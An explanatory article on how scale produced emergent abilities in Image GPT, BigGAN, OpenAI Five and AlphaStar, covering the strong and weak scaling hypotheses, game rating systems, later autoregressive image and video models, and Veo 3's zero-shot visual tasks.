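# Emergent capabilities from large-scale training: Image GPT, BigGAN, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

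## What scale, emergence and general competence mean

Between 2018 and 2020, two AI labs, OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, trained four systems at an unusually large scale for the time. BigGAN (DeepMind, 2018) generated convincing images of a thousand kinds of object. OpenAI Five (2019) beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map. AlphaStar (DeepMind, 2019) reached Grandmaster, the top league of human players, at the strategy game StarCraft II. Image GPT (OpenAI, 2020) was trained only to predict the next pixel of a picture, but its internal workings carried a good deal of information about which objects the picture showed.

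All four systems are part of the debate over whether larger training runs are enough to produce general intelligence, or whether new algorithms, human examples and a lot of engineering are also needed. The debate is hard to follow without knowing roughly what a training run involves, and several of its key words have more than one meaning.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes in a list of numbers (the pixels of a picture, say, or the state of a game) and turns it, through many layers of simple arithmetic, into another list, such as a probability for each possible next word. At the start the parameters are random and the output is useless. Training repeats one small step, often a million times or more. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network and measures the error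 with a formula, the loss. It then works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of parameters, L is the loss on the batch, ∇L is the gradient (the list of slopes) and η is the step size. Nobody writes rules for the task. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, describe this as the break with earlier AI, since programmers used to specify how to solve a problem and a learning algorithm now infers that from data.

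*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, describes how the loss falls as a network learns to predict English text one character at a time. It starts at 8 bits per character, the same as guessing blindly. Matching the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers it to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Near 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. People doing the same task reach about 0.7. Late in training, a small drop in loss can accompany a large change in behaviour. A network that always gets "he" and "she" right has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character lower than one that picks between them at random, but a reader would notice the difference at once.

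In supervised learning, people label the examples with the right answers, which is expensive and limits the supply. In self-supervised learning, developers hide part of the data, such as the next word or pixel, and the hidden part serves as the answer. They often use such a task for pre-training, then train the network further on the task they want it to do (fine-tuning). A linear probe is a stricter test of pre-training. Researchers freeze the network, read off the numbers inside it (its features) and train only a simple linear classifier on them. If that classifier can name the object in a picture, the features must already mostly separate different kinds of object, such as cats and lorries.

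### Transformers, LSTMs and reinforcement learning

The transformer is the architecture, or arrangement of layers, behind Image GPT and most language models. It represents each position in a sequence as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention first updates each position with a weighted mixture of information from other positions, where the weights depend on the content. A small network then processes each position separately. *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (Chen, Radford and colleagues, 2020), the Image GPT paper, explains that attention is the only step that moves information between positions. When the task is to predict the next item, a mask blocks all later items, because the input would otherwise include the answer. The memory that attention needs grows with the square of the sequence's length, so Image GPT worked on images of at most 64 by 64 pixels.

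An LSTM (long short-term memory network) instead reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a memory as it goes. Learned "gates" set how much of the old memory to keep at each step, what to add and how much to pass on. This suits games that hide much of the map, because an enemy who has walked out of view may still matter a minute later. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a single LSTM held 84% of OpenAI Five's parameters. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how AlphaStar combined an LSTM with attention over the units on the map.

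BigGAN belongs to a different family of models, generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. The generator's images improve as the discriminator gets better at detecting them.

Both game-playing systems used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a set of correct answers. A program called the agent receives observations, takes actions and occasionally receives a number called the reward. Training makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than expected and less probable if it led to less. The policy is the network that turns the history of observations into a probability for each action. It is hard to work out which actions led to the reward. A game of Dota 2 takes OpenAI Five about 20,000 steps, and the win or loss comes only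 at the end. OpenAI therefore added smaller rewards during the game for things like collecting gold, a practice called reward shaping.

An agent also needs opponents. In self-play, it plays against present and past copies of itself, so its opponents get stronger as it does. DeepMind extended self-play for AlphaStar by training a league, a population of agents that play one another. Some of these agents play only to find weaknesses in the others.

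### What developers increase when they scale

Scaling a training run means using more computation, more data, more parameters, larger batches or a longer training time. Researchers usually summarize scale by computation, because it rises with most of the others. A common unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Training OpenAI Five took about 770 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 6.7 × 10^22 operations. Berner and colleagues compare it with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten a Go world champion in 2016, and report that OpenAI Five used batches 50 to 150 times larger, a model 20 times larger and a training time 25 times longer.

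OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released a year later, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train. The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is about 1,500 times the figure for OpenAI Five.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that no single number captures scale. DeepMind's language model Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher but took a similar amount of computation to train, so which is "larger" depends on the measure. When someone credits a result to scale, it therefore helps to know which quantity increased and what else changed. A better architecture, a shaped reward or a store of human games to imitate can also improve a system, but none of these is scale in the sense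 used here.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They trace this definition to the idea that a change in quantity can become a change in kind, and to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Their examples are language models. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, until they did much better than chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations (13 billion parameters).

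The threshold can also lie beyond the largest model anyone has built. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than chance when trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, without the architectural changes they had suggested.

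Under this definition, nobody could have predicted the ability by extending the performance curve from smaller models. The threshold for an ability is not fixed, though, and better data may lower it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) both report a dispute over whether the jumps are real or come from how researchers score the answers.

The other meaning concerns intention. Bommasani and colleagues use "emergence" for behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Their main example is in-context learning, GPT-3's ability to take on a task from a description in its prompt with no further training. OpenAI had trained the model to predict text. According to Bommasani and colleagues, OpenAI had neither trained it for this ability nor expected it.

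Arithmetic in GPT-3 is emergent on both definitions, but an ability can meet only one of them. Chen and colleagues ran linear probes on three sizes of Image GPT, using ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Accuracy was 41.9% for the smallest model (76 million parameters), 54.5% for the middle one (455 million) and 60.3% for the third (1.4 billion). Guessing would score 0.1%, so the smallest model already had the ability, and it improved with size. Object recognition in Image GPT is emergent in the sense that nobody trained for it but, on these numbers, not in the sense of Wei and colleagues.

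### Trained skill, by-product ability and general competence

We can sort a system's abilities into three levels. The first, a **trained skill**, is performance on the task that the developers optimised. It is like getting faster at crosswords by doing one every day. BigGAN's images, OpenAI Five's victory and AlphaStar's ranking are all trained skills, even if it was surprising that the training worked.

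A **by-product ability** is a useful ability that was not part of the objective. For example, the crossword solver may learn the rivers of France, which helps in a quiz. Image GPT's grasp of objects is a by-product ability, and OpenAI's *Image GPT* explains why it was less expected than those of language models. Text often contains examples of the later task, such as questions followed by answers or articles followed by summaries, but a row of pixels includes no label for what it depicts.

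**General competence** is the ability to do well at many new tasks with little or no further training. A good new shop assistant can run the till, sort a delivery and calm an angry customer, each after a few words of explanation. In-context learning in GPT-3 was a step towards this, since one model could attempt many tasks from a prompt. A win at Dota 2 is much weaker evidence of general competence, because OpenAI Five played no other game and used only 17 of Dota 2's 117 characters.

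### The strong and weak scaling hypotheses

Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* states a strong and a weak form of the claim that scale leads to general competence. The strong form holds that once researchers find an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally", because such behavior eventually becomes the simplest way to lower the loss across so many varied tasks and so much data. Branwen's examples of such architectures are attention and convolutions (small filters that slide across an image). He thought OpenAI was betting the company on this idea.

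Branwen ascribed what he called the weak scaling hypothesis to DeepMind, whose researchers might have described their plans differently. It holds that general intelligence requires researchers to "find the right algorithms", in effect rebuilding the mammalian brain module by module. Each module will be large and expensive, so computation is necessary, but the modules "still need to be invented & finetuned piece by piece". Both hypotheses hold that small systems will not be enough, but they differ on how much invention remains once the computers are big enough.

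Branwen's essay cites all four systems in a single paragraph under the heading "Blessings Of Scale", a term for the observation that neural networks learn faster, better and more stably as the network, the data and the problem grow. It cites Image GPT as a simple architecture that rivals complicated ones once it is large enough, and OpenAI Five for training stably with batches of millions. It cites BigGAN for benefiting from unusually large batches and coping with a very large dataset, and AlphaStar for reaching human level with hundreds of competing players.

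These are quite different quantities to gather under one word. For BigGAN, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) found in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* that larger batches improved the images but also made training unstable, to the point of complete collapse. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen judged that the hypothesis "holds up", though according to a 2025 note, one predicted benefit, resistance to images designed to mislead a classifier, remained unproven.

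### How to read Elo and TrueSkill ratings

Results in games usually come as ratings, and a rating is a statement about chances of winning. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player a number. If one player leads another by D points, the expected score (wins plus half of any draws) is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In the Elo rating system, a player with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of games, and one with a 200-point lead about 76%. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was an upset.

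Ratings such as Elo measure only differences in strength between players in the same pool. Vinyals and colleagues measured AlphaStar against people with the game's own matchmaking rating and used Elo for internal tests. They set zero Elo as the rating of a bot that never acts in one set of those tests, and as the rating of the game's strong built-in "Elite" bot in another, so an Elo of 1,500 in the first set is not comparable to 1,500 in the second. A single rating also cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and StarCraft strategies do form such cycles.

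TrueSkill (Herbrich and Graepel, 2006) is a generalisation of Elo that Microsoft developed for online games. It can infer one player's skill from a team's results. It represents each player's skill as a bell curve, which peaks at the best estimate and is wider when that estimate is less certain.

On OpenAI's version of the scale, a gap of about 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins 80% of the time, and a gap of 10 means about 85%. Random play scores 0, a hand-written bot that can defeat beginners but not amateurs scores about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions scores 254. The distance from random play to that version is equivalent to a series of about thirty agents, each of which beats the one before it 80% of the time. Equal gains on the scale are not equally hard to make. Berner and colleagues suspect that their agent rose quickly to 200 early in training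 partly because it is easier to learn to beat bad players consistently.

BigGAN doesn't compete against opponents, so its developers relied on two automatic measures of image quality, the Inception Score (higher is better) and the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID (lower is better). Real ImageNet photographs have an Inception Score of 233.

### The four systems

| System | Year | Training objective | What the developers increased | Headline result | Source |
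|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 2018 | Generate images that the discriminator classifies as real | Batch size (8 times) and parameters (2 to 4 times) | Inception Score up from 52.5 to 166.5, FID down from 18.65 to 7.4, at 128 × 128 pixels | Brock and colleagues |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | Maximise a shaped reward at Dota 2, through self-play | Batch size, parameters and training time | 2–0 win over the world champions, team OG | Berner and colleagues |
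| AlphaStar | 2019 | Imitate human games, then win against a league of agents | Number of agents and training time (12 agents, each on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days) | Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked players | Vinyals and colleagues |
| Image GPT | 2020 | Predict the next pixel | Parameters (76 million to 6.8 billion) and, for the largest model, data | 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe | Chen and colleagues |

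## Image GPT: learning to recognise objects by predicting pixels

OpenAI built Image GPT to test whether the method behind its language model GPT-2, which learns by predicting the next word of a text, would also work on images. According to Chen and colleagues, computer vision researchers in the mid-2000s often trained networks without labels to prepare them for later tasks, but largely stopped when better training techniques and large labelled datasets made this unnecessary. By 2020, training without labels was standard practice for language, but transformers trained this way had not yet produced strong features for classifying images.

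OpenAI thought it might work because a model that can generate varied pictures with recognisable objects probably has to represent internally which kinds of object exist. Researchers call this idea "analysis by synthesis". For instance, to complete the bottom half of a photograph of a dog, a model needs features that distinguish dogs from sofas, even if it has never seen either word.

### Turning a picture into a sequence

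A transformer works on a one-dimensional sequence, so Chen and colleagues first had to turn each picture into one. A standard ImageNet crop is 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, which makes a sequence of 150,528 numbers. At that length, even a single layer of attention would not fit on a graphics chip, so they shrank the pictures to 32 by 32, 48 by 48 or 64 by 64 pixels. They went no smaller than 32 by 32 because people get much worse at naming objects in pictures below that size.

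Even a 32 by 32 picture contains 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 × 3). To shorten the sequence further, the researchers clustered the colours in the data to pick 512 representative ones, then replaced each pixel with the number of its nearest match. The resulting sequence has 1,024 numbers, a third of the original length, and needs about a ninth of the memory for attention. At 48 by 48 the length falls from 6,912 to 2,304, and at 64 by 64 from 12,288 to 4,096.

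The model processes pixels row by row from the top left. Its design doesn't encode the image's two-dimensional layout, so it has to learn from the data which pixels are neighbours. In an image 32 pixels wide, for example, it has to learn that the 33rd pixel lies directly below the first. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images at the time, have this spatial structure built in because their filters slide over small groups of adjacent pixels.

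### Predicting each pixel from the ones before it

The model gives a whole picture a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its pixels, each one conditional on all the pixels before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the picture, xᵢ is the palette colour of pixel i, and n is the number of pixels. At every position the model outputs 512 probabilities, one for each colour. Training minimises the average of −log p(x) over the training pictures. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each pixel adds its own penalty. If the model gives the true colour a probability of one half, the penalty is one bit. A model that has learned nothing and spreads the probability evenly over the palette gets a penalty of nine bits per pixel.

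The network is nearly identical to GPT-2. OpenAI trained the three smaller versions on ImageNet photographs without their labels, for a million steps of 128 pictures each. It trained the largest for two million steps of 64 pictures each, on ImageNet plus 100 million web images that it had filtered to resemble ImageNet.

For the linear probe, the researchers take the output of one layer of the frozen model. This output is a list of numbers for each pixel position (1,536 numbers in the 1.4-billion-parameter model). They average the lists over all positions and fit the classifier on the average. They repeat this for different layers and report the result from the best one.

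### Accuracy rose with size, but also with resolution

These ImageNet results come from the revised version of Chen and colleagues' paper, whose text misprints the size of the 1.4-billion-parameter model as 1.4 million.

| Parameters | Image size | Training pictures | Features in the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 million | 32 × 32 | ImageNet | 512 | 41.9% |
| 455 million | 32 × 32 | ImageNet | 1,024 | 54.5% |
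| 1.4 billion | 32 × 32 | ImageNet | 1,536 | 60.3% |
| 1.4 billion | 48 × 48 | ImageNet | 1,536 | 65.2% |
| 6.8 billion | 64 × 64 | ImageNet and 100 million web images | 3,072 | 68.7% |
| 6.8 billion | 64 × 64 | ImageNet and 100 million web images | 15,360 (five layers joined) | 72.0% |

Only the first three rows show the effect of model size with image size and data held fixed. The fourth shows that larger images alone added about five points. After that, model size, resolution and data all change together, so the table does not show how much each contributed to the rise to 68.7%. The final step to 72.0% came from fitting a new linear classifier on more features, without further pre-training. Chen and colleagues joined the features of five neighbouring layers to make the comparison fairer, because rival methods reported results from 8,192 features. In the ICML conference version of the paper,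 they had reported 69.0% from a model that predicted a learned compressed code instead of pixels.

The largest model has no results on other tests because OpenAI had to move to different supercomputers before the experiments finished, but the 1.4-billion-parameter model has several. A linear probe on this model reached 96.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pictures in ten categories. The best competing model trained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures scored 95.3%, and a conventional network trained with ImageNet labels scored 94%. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, accuracy rose to 99.0%, matching the best model trained with ImageNet labels.

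CIFAR-10 suits Image GPT unusually well because its pictures are the size the model trained on, while the competing models trained on much larger ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and point to their results on STL-10, a set of 96 by 96 pictures. They shrank these to 32 by 32 for Image GPT, which still scored 95.5%, against 94.2% for the best competing model. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, Image GPT led on the linear probe but fell behind after fine-tuning, with 88.5% against 91.7% for a network that had learned from labels.

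### The best features are in the middle

Image GPT's features improved up to about the middle layer and then got worse. In a network trained to classify, features usually improve with depth, and the best ones come just before the output. Using Image GPT's final layer instead of its best one lowered its CIFAR-10 score by 2.4 points, which was more than its lead over the nearest competitor.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model works in two phases. In the earlier layers, each position gathers information from the pixels around it and builds a description of the whole picture. The later layers use that description to choose the next colour, and lose some of the information a classifier needs in the process. This account would explain the pattern, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

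The researchers also saved the three smaller models at five points during training and probed each copy. As the prediction loss fell, probe accuracy rose. This matters for the argument about scale because developers can usually lower the loss by adding computation, but that helps with object recognition only if accuracy rises as the loss falls. The larger models also had better features than the smaller ones at the same loss. Size therefore seems to improve the features in some way other than by improving the predictions, and the paper doesn't explain how.

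The researchers also hid a random 15% of the pixels and trained a model to fill them in, as the language model BERT does with words. With a linear probe on ImageNet, this model scored 6 points lower than the one trained to predict pixels in order. After fine-tuning it scored marginally higher, at 66.5% against 66.3%, so the two tests ranked the models differently.

### How impressive was it in 2020?

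SimCLR, another method from the same year for learning from unlabelled pictures, was more accurate than Image GPT and used far fewer parameters. It reached 76.5% on ImageNet with 375 million parameters, about an eighteenth of the largest Image GPT's 6.8 billion. Even a SimCLR network with 24 million parameters scored 69.3%, slightly more than the largest Image GPT scored using a single layer. Image GPT did beat BigBiGAN, a descendant of BigGAN that scored 61.3% with 86 million parameters, but only with much larger models.

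The difference in compute was larger still. OpenAI estimated that training the 1.4-billion-parameter model took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100 graphics chip. A model trained with MoCo, a method similar to SimCLR, needed about 70 days for similar performance, or 36 times less compute. OpenAI concluded that Image GPT required too much compute for practical use and called the work a proof of concept.

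But SimCLR and MoCo rely on more built-in knowledge about images. They are contrastive methods, which make two altered copies of a photograph, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and train the network to give both copies similar features and to give other photographs different ones. This builds in the assumption that cropping or recolouring a photograph doesn't change what object it shows. Their networks were also convolutional, so the two-dimensional layout of a picture was part of their design. Image GPT had neither advantage. OpenAI took the result as evidence that computation can replace hand-coded knowledge about images. The results support that, but the replacement takes a great deal of computation.

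Image GPT learned useful features of objects, but it was far from able to learn a new task from a handful of examples. Chen and colleagues tested it with four labelled CIFAR-10 pictures per category, 40 in all. A linear probe on the 1.4-billion-parameter model reached 73.2% accuracy, so its features already separated the ten categories fairly well. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same pictures gave only 42.1%, because it quickly memorised them. FixMatch, a method designed for scarce labels, reached 88.6%.

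### From pixels to patches and tokens

Later researchers kept training models to predict what comes next in an image, but most stopped predicting one pixel at a time. *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes AIM, a family of Apple models that predict a picture one square patch at a time. Each picture becomes a sequence of about 250 patches, a quarter of the length of Image GPT's shortest sequence, even though the pictures are far more detailed. The model predicts the pixel values of the next patch, and the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and real values.

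Apple trained AIM models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion web images, and the largest reached 84.0% on ImageNet. Meta's 1.1-billion-parameter DINOv2 scored 86.4%, but it used higher-resolution images, which El-Nouby and colleagues think add 1 to 1.5 points. DINOv2 uses a joint-embedding method. These methods, which include contrastive ones, train a network so that its features for one view of an image match or predict its features for another view.

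AIM's 84.0% and Image GPT's 72.0% are not directly comparable because they were measured with different probes. Image GPT's probe took a plain average over all positions, while AIM's "attentive probe" learns which positions to give more weight. On the smallest AIM model, replacing the plain average with the attentive probe alone raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.2%.

AIM confirmed two of Image GPT's findings on a larger scale. Accuracy again improved as loss fell, and the best features again came from a layer before the last, the 20th of 32 in the largest model. El-Nouby and colleagues saw no sign that performance was levelling off. Above 1.2 billion parameters, though, each model was more than twice as large as the one before it but scored at most one point higher on ImageNet.

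El-Nouby and colleagues changed more than the scale. They put a second network, with many parameters of its own, on top of the transformer to make the pixel predictions, which raised the linear probe from 64.0% to 70.0% in a test on the smallest model. If the two-phase account of Image GPT is right, one would expect this sort of improvement, because the transformer has less of the second phase to do. The data also involved some human guidance. Apple selected the 2 billion images from 12.8 billion by how well each one matched its caption, then drew a fifth of the training pictures from ImageNet. When the researchers trained on ImageNet alone, even the smallest model overfitted, so the extra data was probably essential at these sizes.

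Rajasegaran, Radosavovic and colleagues (2025), a group at Meta and Berkeley, extended the approach to video with the Toto models, described in *An Empirical Study of Autoregressive Pre-training from Videos*. A separate, previously trained network compresses each frame into 256 codes from a vocabulary of about 8,000, and the transformer predicts the next code over sequences of 16 frames. After training on about a trillion codes, the 1.1-billion-parameter model reached 75.3% on ImageNet. The best features came from layers about halfway through the network, as in Image GPT.

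Rajasegaran and colleagues compare this result with the 72.0% scored by the 6.8-billion-parameter Image GPT, and attribute the improvement to the larger dataset and the use of codes instead of pixels. But part of the gap must come from the test. Toto's figure relies on a learned weighting of positions, which added 7.9 points over plain averaging in one of their experiments. If it helped Image GPT as much, the old 1.4-billion-parameter model would score about 73%, not far behind a Toto model of similar size. The researchers also found that Toto's loss falls more slowly with computation than GPT-3's (by about 8% for every tenfold increase, against about 10%), though they warn that the two losses aren't directly comparable. They suspect that Toto's loss falls more slowly because consecutive video frames are nearly the same.

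### The price of staying with single pixels

In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025), Yan, Liang and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated how much computation it would take to make Image GPT's original task competitive. They trained transformers on JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million pictures. For each of several computation budgets, they trained larger models on fewer pictures and smaller models on more, and noted which size did best. A trend line through these best cases shows how to divide a larger budget between model size and number of pictures. To check the line, they predicted that a run of 3.5 × 10^20 operations, five times their previous largest at that resolution, would score 46.39% on ImageNet with a linear probe. When they trained the model, it scored 46.41%.

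At a resolution of 32 by 32, the best ratio of training data to model size turned out to be more than 400 pixels per parameter, compared with about 20 tokens per parameter for language models. A single pixel carries much less meaning than a word, since the same grey pixel could belong to almost anything. By this standard, the 1.4-billion-parameter Image GPT was much too large for its training run, which processed only about 96 pixels per parameter at that resolution. A smaller model trained for longer would probably have done better at the same cost.

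Image GPT's 455-million-parameter model scored 54.5%, eight points more than the DeepMind model, although it used about the same computation (3.6 × 10^20 operations, by the common estimate of six per parameter per pixel). The most likely explanation is the training data. Image GPT trained on ImageNet photographs, whereas Yan and colleagues chose JFT-300M partly so that their results would not depend on ImageNet. Some of Image GPT's accuracy may therefore come from training on the same kind of picture as those in the test.

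Yan and colleagues extend their trend lines to 10^24 operations and project an accuracy of 79.0% at 32 by 32 pixels and 84.9% at 64 by 64. Reaching 84.9% would take a model of 81 billion parameters but only half a billion images, so the bottleneck is computation rather than data. They expect such training to become feasible within five years. It is technically feasible now, since the largest AI training runs already use about a hundred times as much computation. However, two established methods, masked autoencoders and DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2), reach comparable accuracy with 2 to 5 × 10^20 operations, thousands of times less.

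The projection also extends far beyond the evidence, to almost 3,000 times the computation of the run that Yan and colleagues used to check the trend. At 64 by 64 pixels, it adds about 11 percentage points of accuracy for every tenfold increase in computation. Two more such increases would take accuracy past 100%, so the trend must slow at some point. They also say that larger models may behave differently.

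### Predicting features instead of pixels

Single pixels carry so little meaning that a model might learn more by predicting something else. In *Next-Embedding Prediction Makes Strong Vision Learners*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) divided pictures into patches, turned each patch into an embedding (a list of numbers that the network learns to compute), and trained a transformer to predict the next embedding. The smaller of their two models reached 83.8% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, about the same as a masked autoencoder of that size. With a linear probe it scored 14.1% at best, far below even the smallest Image GPT. But a low probe score doesn't always mean that a model has learned little. Xu and colleagues explain that their model's output stays close to the embedding of a patch, so the probe has access to little of what the deeper layers compute.

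Pixel prediction is still competitive for some tasks. In *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a masked autoencoder called Pixio, which reconstructs hidden parts of a picture from the visible parts. They hid large blocks, because a model can fill a small gap by copying nearby pixels without learning much. They also enlarged the part of the network that generates the pixels, after finding that the best features in the original design came well before the end of its main part, as Chen and colleagues had also seen. Pixio's largest version had 5.4 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion web images. A compressed version with 631 million parameters beat a larger model from Meta's DINOv3 family at estimating distances in indoor photographs, with an error of 0.268 against 0.320. Most of the paper's tests concern depth, 3D shape and the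 outlines of objects, where fine detail counts, so they provide less evidence about whether pixels are a good target for learning what an object is.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), at Peking University and ByteDance, made the most direct comparison of prediction targets in *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction*. They trained the same network to predict the next frame of a video, or a wider crop of a still picture, and varied only what it had to output. The network reached 75.8% on ImageNet when it predicted pixels, 81.0% when it predicted the features of a slowly updated copy of itself, and 84.5% when it predicted the features of a frozen DINOv2 model. More than half of the gain over pixels therefore did not depend on an existing vision model.

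Their full system, VANE, has a billion parameters and scores 87.5%, close to the 88.2% of a DINOv3 model of similar size. But it relies on DINOv2 for its targets, and a large DINOv2 model scores 86.1% on the same test, so much of VANE's ability to name objects may come from DINOv2. Training on video helped much more with recognising motion. On Something-Something v2, which tests whether a model can tell actions apart in short clips, Yao and colleagues report 75.9% for VANE and 50.7% for DINOv2.

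## Image and video generators that solve visual tasks from a prompt

Image GPT's features were only useful once someone had trained a classifier on them. Newer generators can often solve visual tasks without one. A user supplies a picture and a written instruction, and the generator produces the answer, such as a drawing of every edge in a photograph or a video of a dot moving through a maze. If a generator can do this for tasks that nobody trained it on, it has an ability that arose as a by-product of training, like Image GPT's, but is much easier to use. Such an ability may also be a step towards general competence in vision.

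In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used the company's video generator, Veo 3, to make a broad case that video generators can solve visual tasks from a prompt. They argue that computer vision uses a separate program for each task, as language processing did before GPT-3, and that video models will replace most of those programs.

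Most current video generators are diffusion models. A GAN's generator produces an image in one pass, but a diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it over many steps. A video diffusion model usually does this for all the frames of a clip together.

### What Veo 3 could do

In every test, the researchers gave Veo an instruction and an image to use as the first frame, and Veo generated an eight-second video of 192 frames. For a first survey of 62 tasks, the researchers generated 12 videos per task and judged for themselves how many had succeeded.

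Veo 3 sharpened a blurred picture in all 12 attempts and traced the edges in a photograph in 11. It guided a mouse through a maze to cheese twice and popped numbered bubbles in the right order once. A tool retrieved a walnut from an aquarium in 11 videos, but it avoided passing through the glass in only one.

Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability. This standard is lenient, since one success in twelve could be luck on some tasks. They therefore measured seven tasks more carefully: edge detection, segmentation (colouring in each object), separating animals from their background, image editing, mazes, symmetry and visual analogies. Each test used up to about 50 pictures, usually with ten attempts at each. The survey and these tests produced 18,384 videos in total, including those from the earlier Veo 2.

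### One maze, from prompt to score

The maze test begins with a picture of white paths and black walls, with a red circle at the start and a green circle at the goal. The prompt describes an animation in which the red circle slides along the white path and stops on the green circle. It also includes instructions not to change the maze or move the camera, because Veo tends to add movement to any scene.

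The researchers then track the red circle through the video frame by frame. An attempt succeeds if the circle reaches the goal without jumping over or cutting through a wall, and the goal doesn't change. A maze counts as solved if at least one of Veo's ten attempts succeeds.

For comparison, the researchers asked Google's image editor Nano Banana to draw the route in blue and the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to list the squares along it. Gemini received each maze as a picture or as text with one character per square.

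| Maze | Veo 2 | Veo 3 | Nano Banana | Gemini, from a picture | Gemini, from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 14% | 78% | 74% | 16% | 92% |
| 7 × 7 | 2% | 38% | 40% | 8% | 72% |
| 9 × 9 | 2% | 12% | 22% | 0% | 8% |
| Irregular | 0% | 75% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

Veo 3 did far better than Veo 2 on the mazes, but its score fell quickly as they got larger. Its most distinctive success was on the irregular mazes, though the 40 in the test were flipped and rotated copies of only ten drawings.

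### Ten attempts or one?

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.14 and k = 10, this gives 78%, which is Veo 3's score on the smallest mazes. If all the mazes are equally hard, we'd therefore expect this score from a model that fails six out of seven attempts. If some mazes are much easier than others, the single-attempt success rate is higher than 14%.

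In the animal test, the researchers checked whether the last frame showed the right number of animals. Guessing a number from one to nine would be right at least once in ten attempts for 69% of the pictures. Veo 2 did about as well as guessing, and Veo 3 reached 93%.

For some tasks, the researchers also report results for the best frame of each video, which they could identify only by comparing frames with the correct answer. For edge detection, they chose the best of 1,920 frames from ten videos. Veo 3 scored 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.57 for Veo 2. When they used only the last frame of each video, Veo 3 scored 0.74.

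Wiedemer and colleagues see the gain from repeated attempts as a reason for optimism, because a program could check the answers and pick out the good ones, which would work for mazes. Where no such program exists, one can take the most common answer instead. *Thinking with Video* (Tong, Mou and colleagues, 2025) did this with OpenAI's Sora 2 on a geometric puzzle, and accuracy rose from 68% with one video to 90% with five.

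But voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. On visual analogies that involved reflecting or rotating an object, Veo 3 tended to flip or turn the object along the wrong axis. It scored below the one-in-three chance level, and voting over ten attempts lowered its score further.

The wording of the prompt mattered too. Wiedemer and colleagues tried ten ways of asking Veo 3 to complete a symmetrical pattern. On patterns of random colours, the share of single attempts that produced a perfect frame ranged from 4% to 68% depending on the wording. They conclude that their scores are a lower bound on what the model can do. That conclusion is fair, but someone with a new task won't know which wording works best.

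### Image generators against specialist vision models

Veo 3 was usually less accurate than models built for one task. On an edge detection test, it reached 0.77, compared with 0.90 for a specialist model. It also failed to make a usable depth map, in which brightness shows how near each point is, and mostly separated the foreground from the background.

Wiedemer and colleagues reply that GPT-3 also trailed specialist models on many tasks, but that language models replaced them anyway. They expect prices to fall. They also compare Veo 3 to a language model before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and give answers in the right form.

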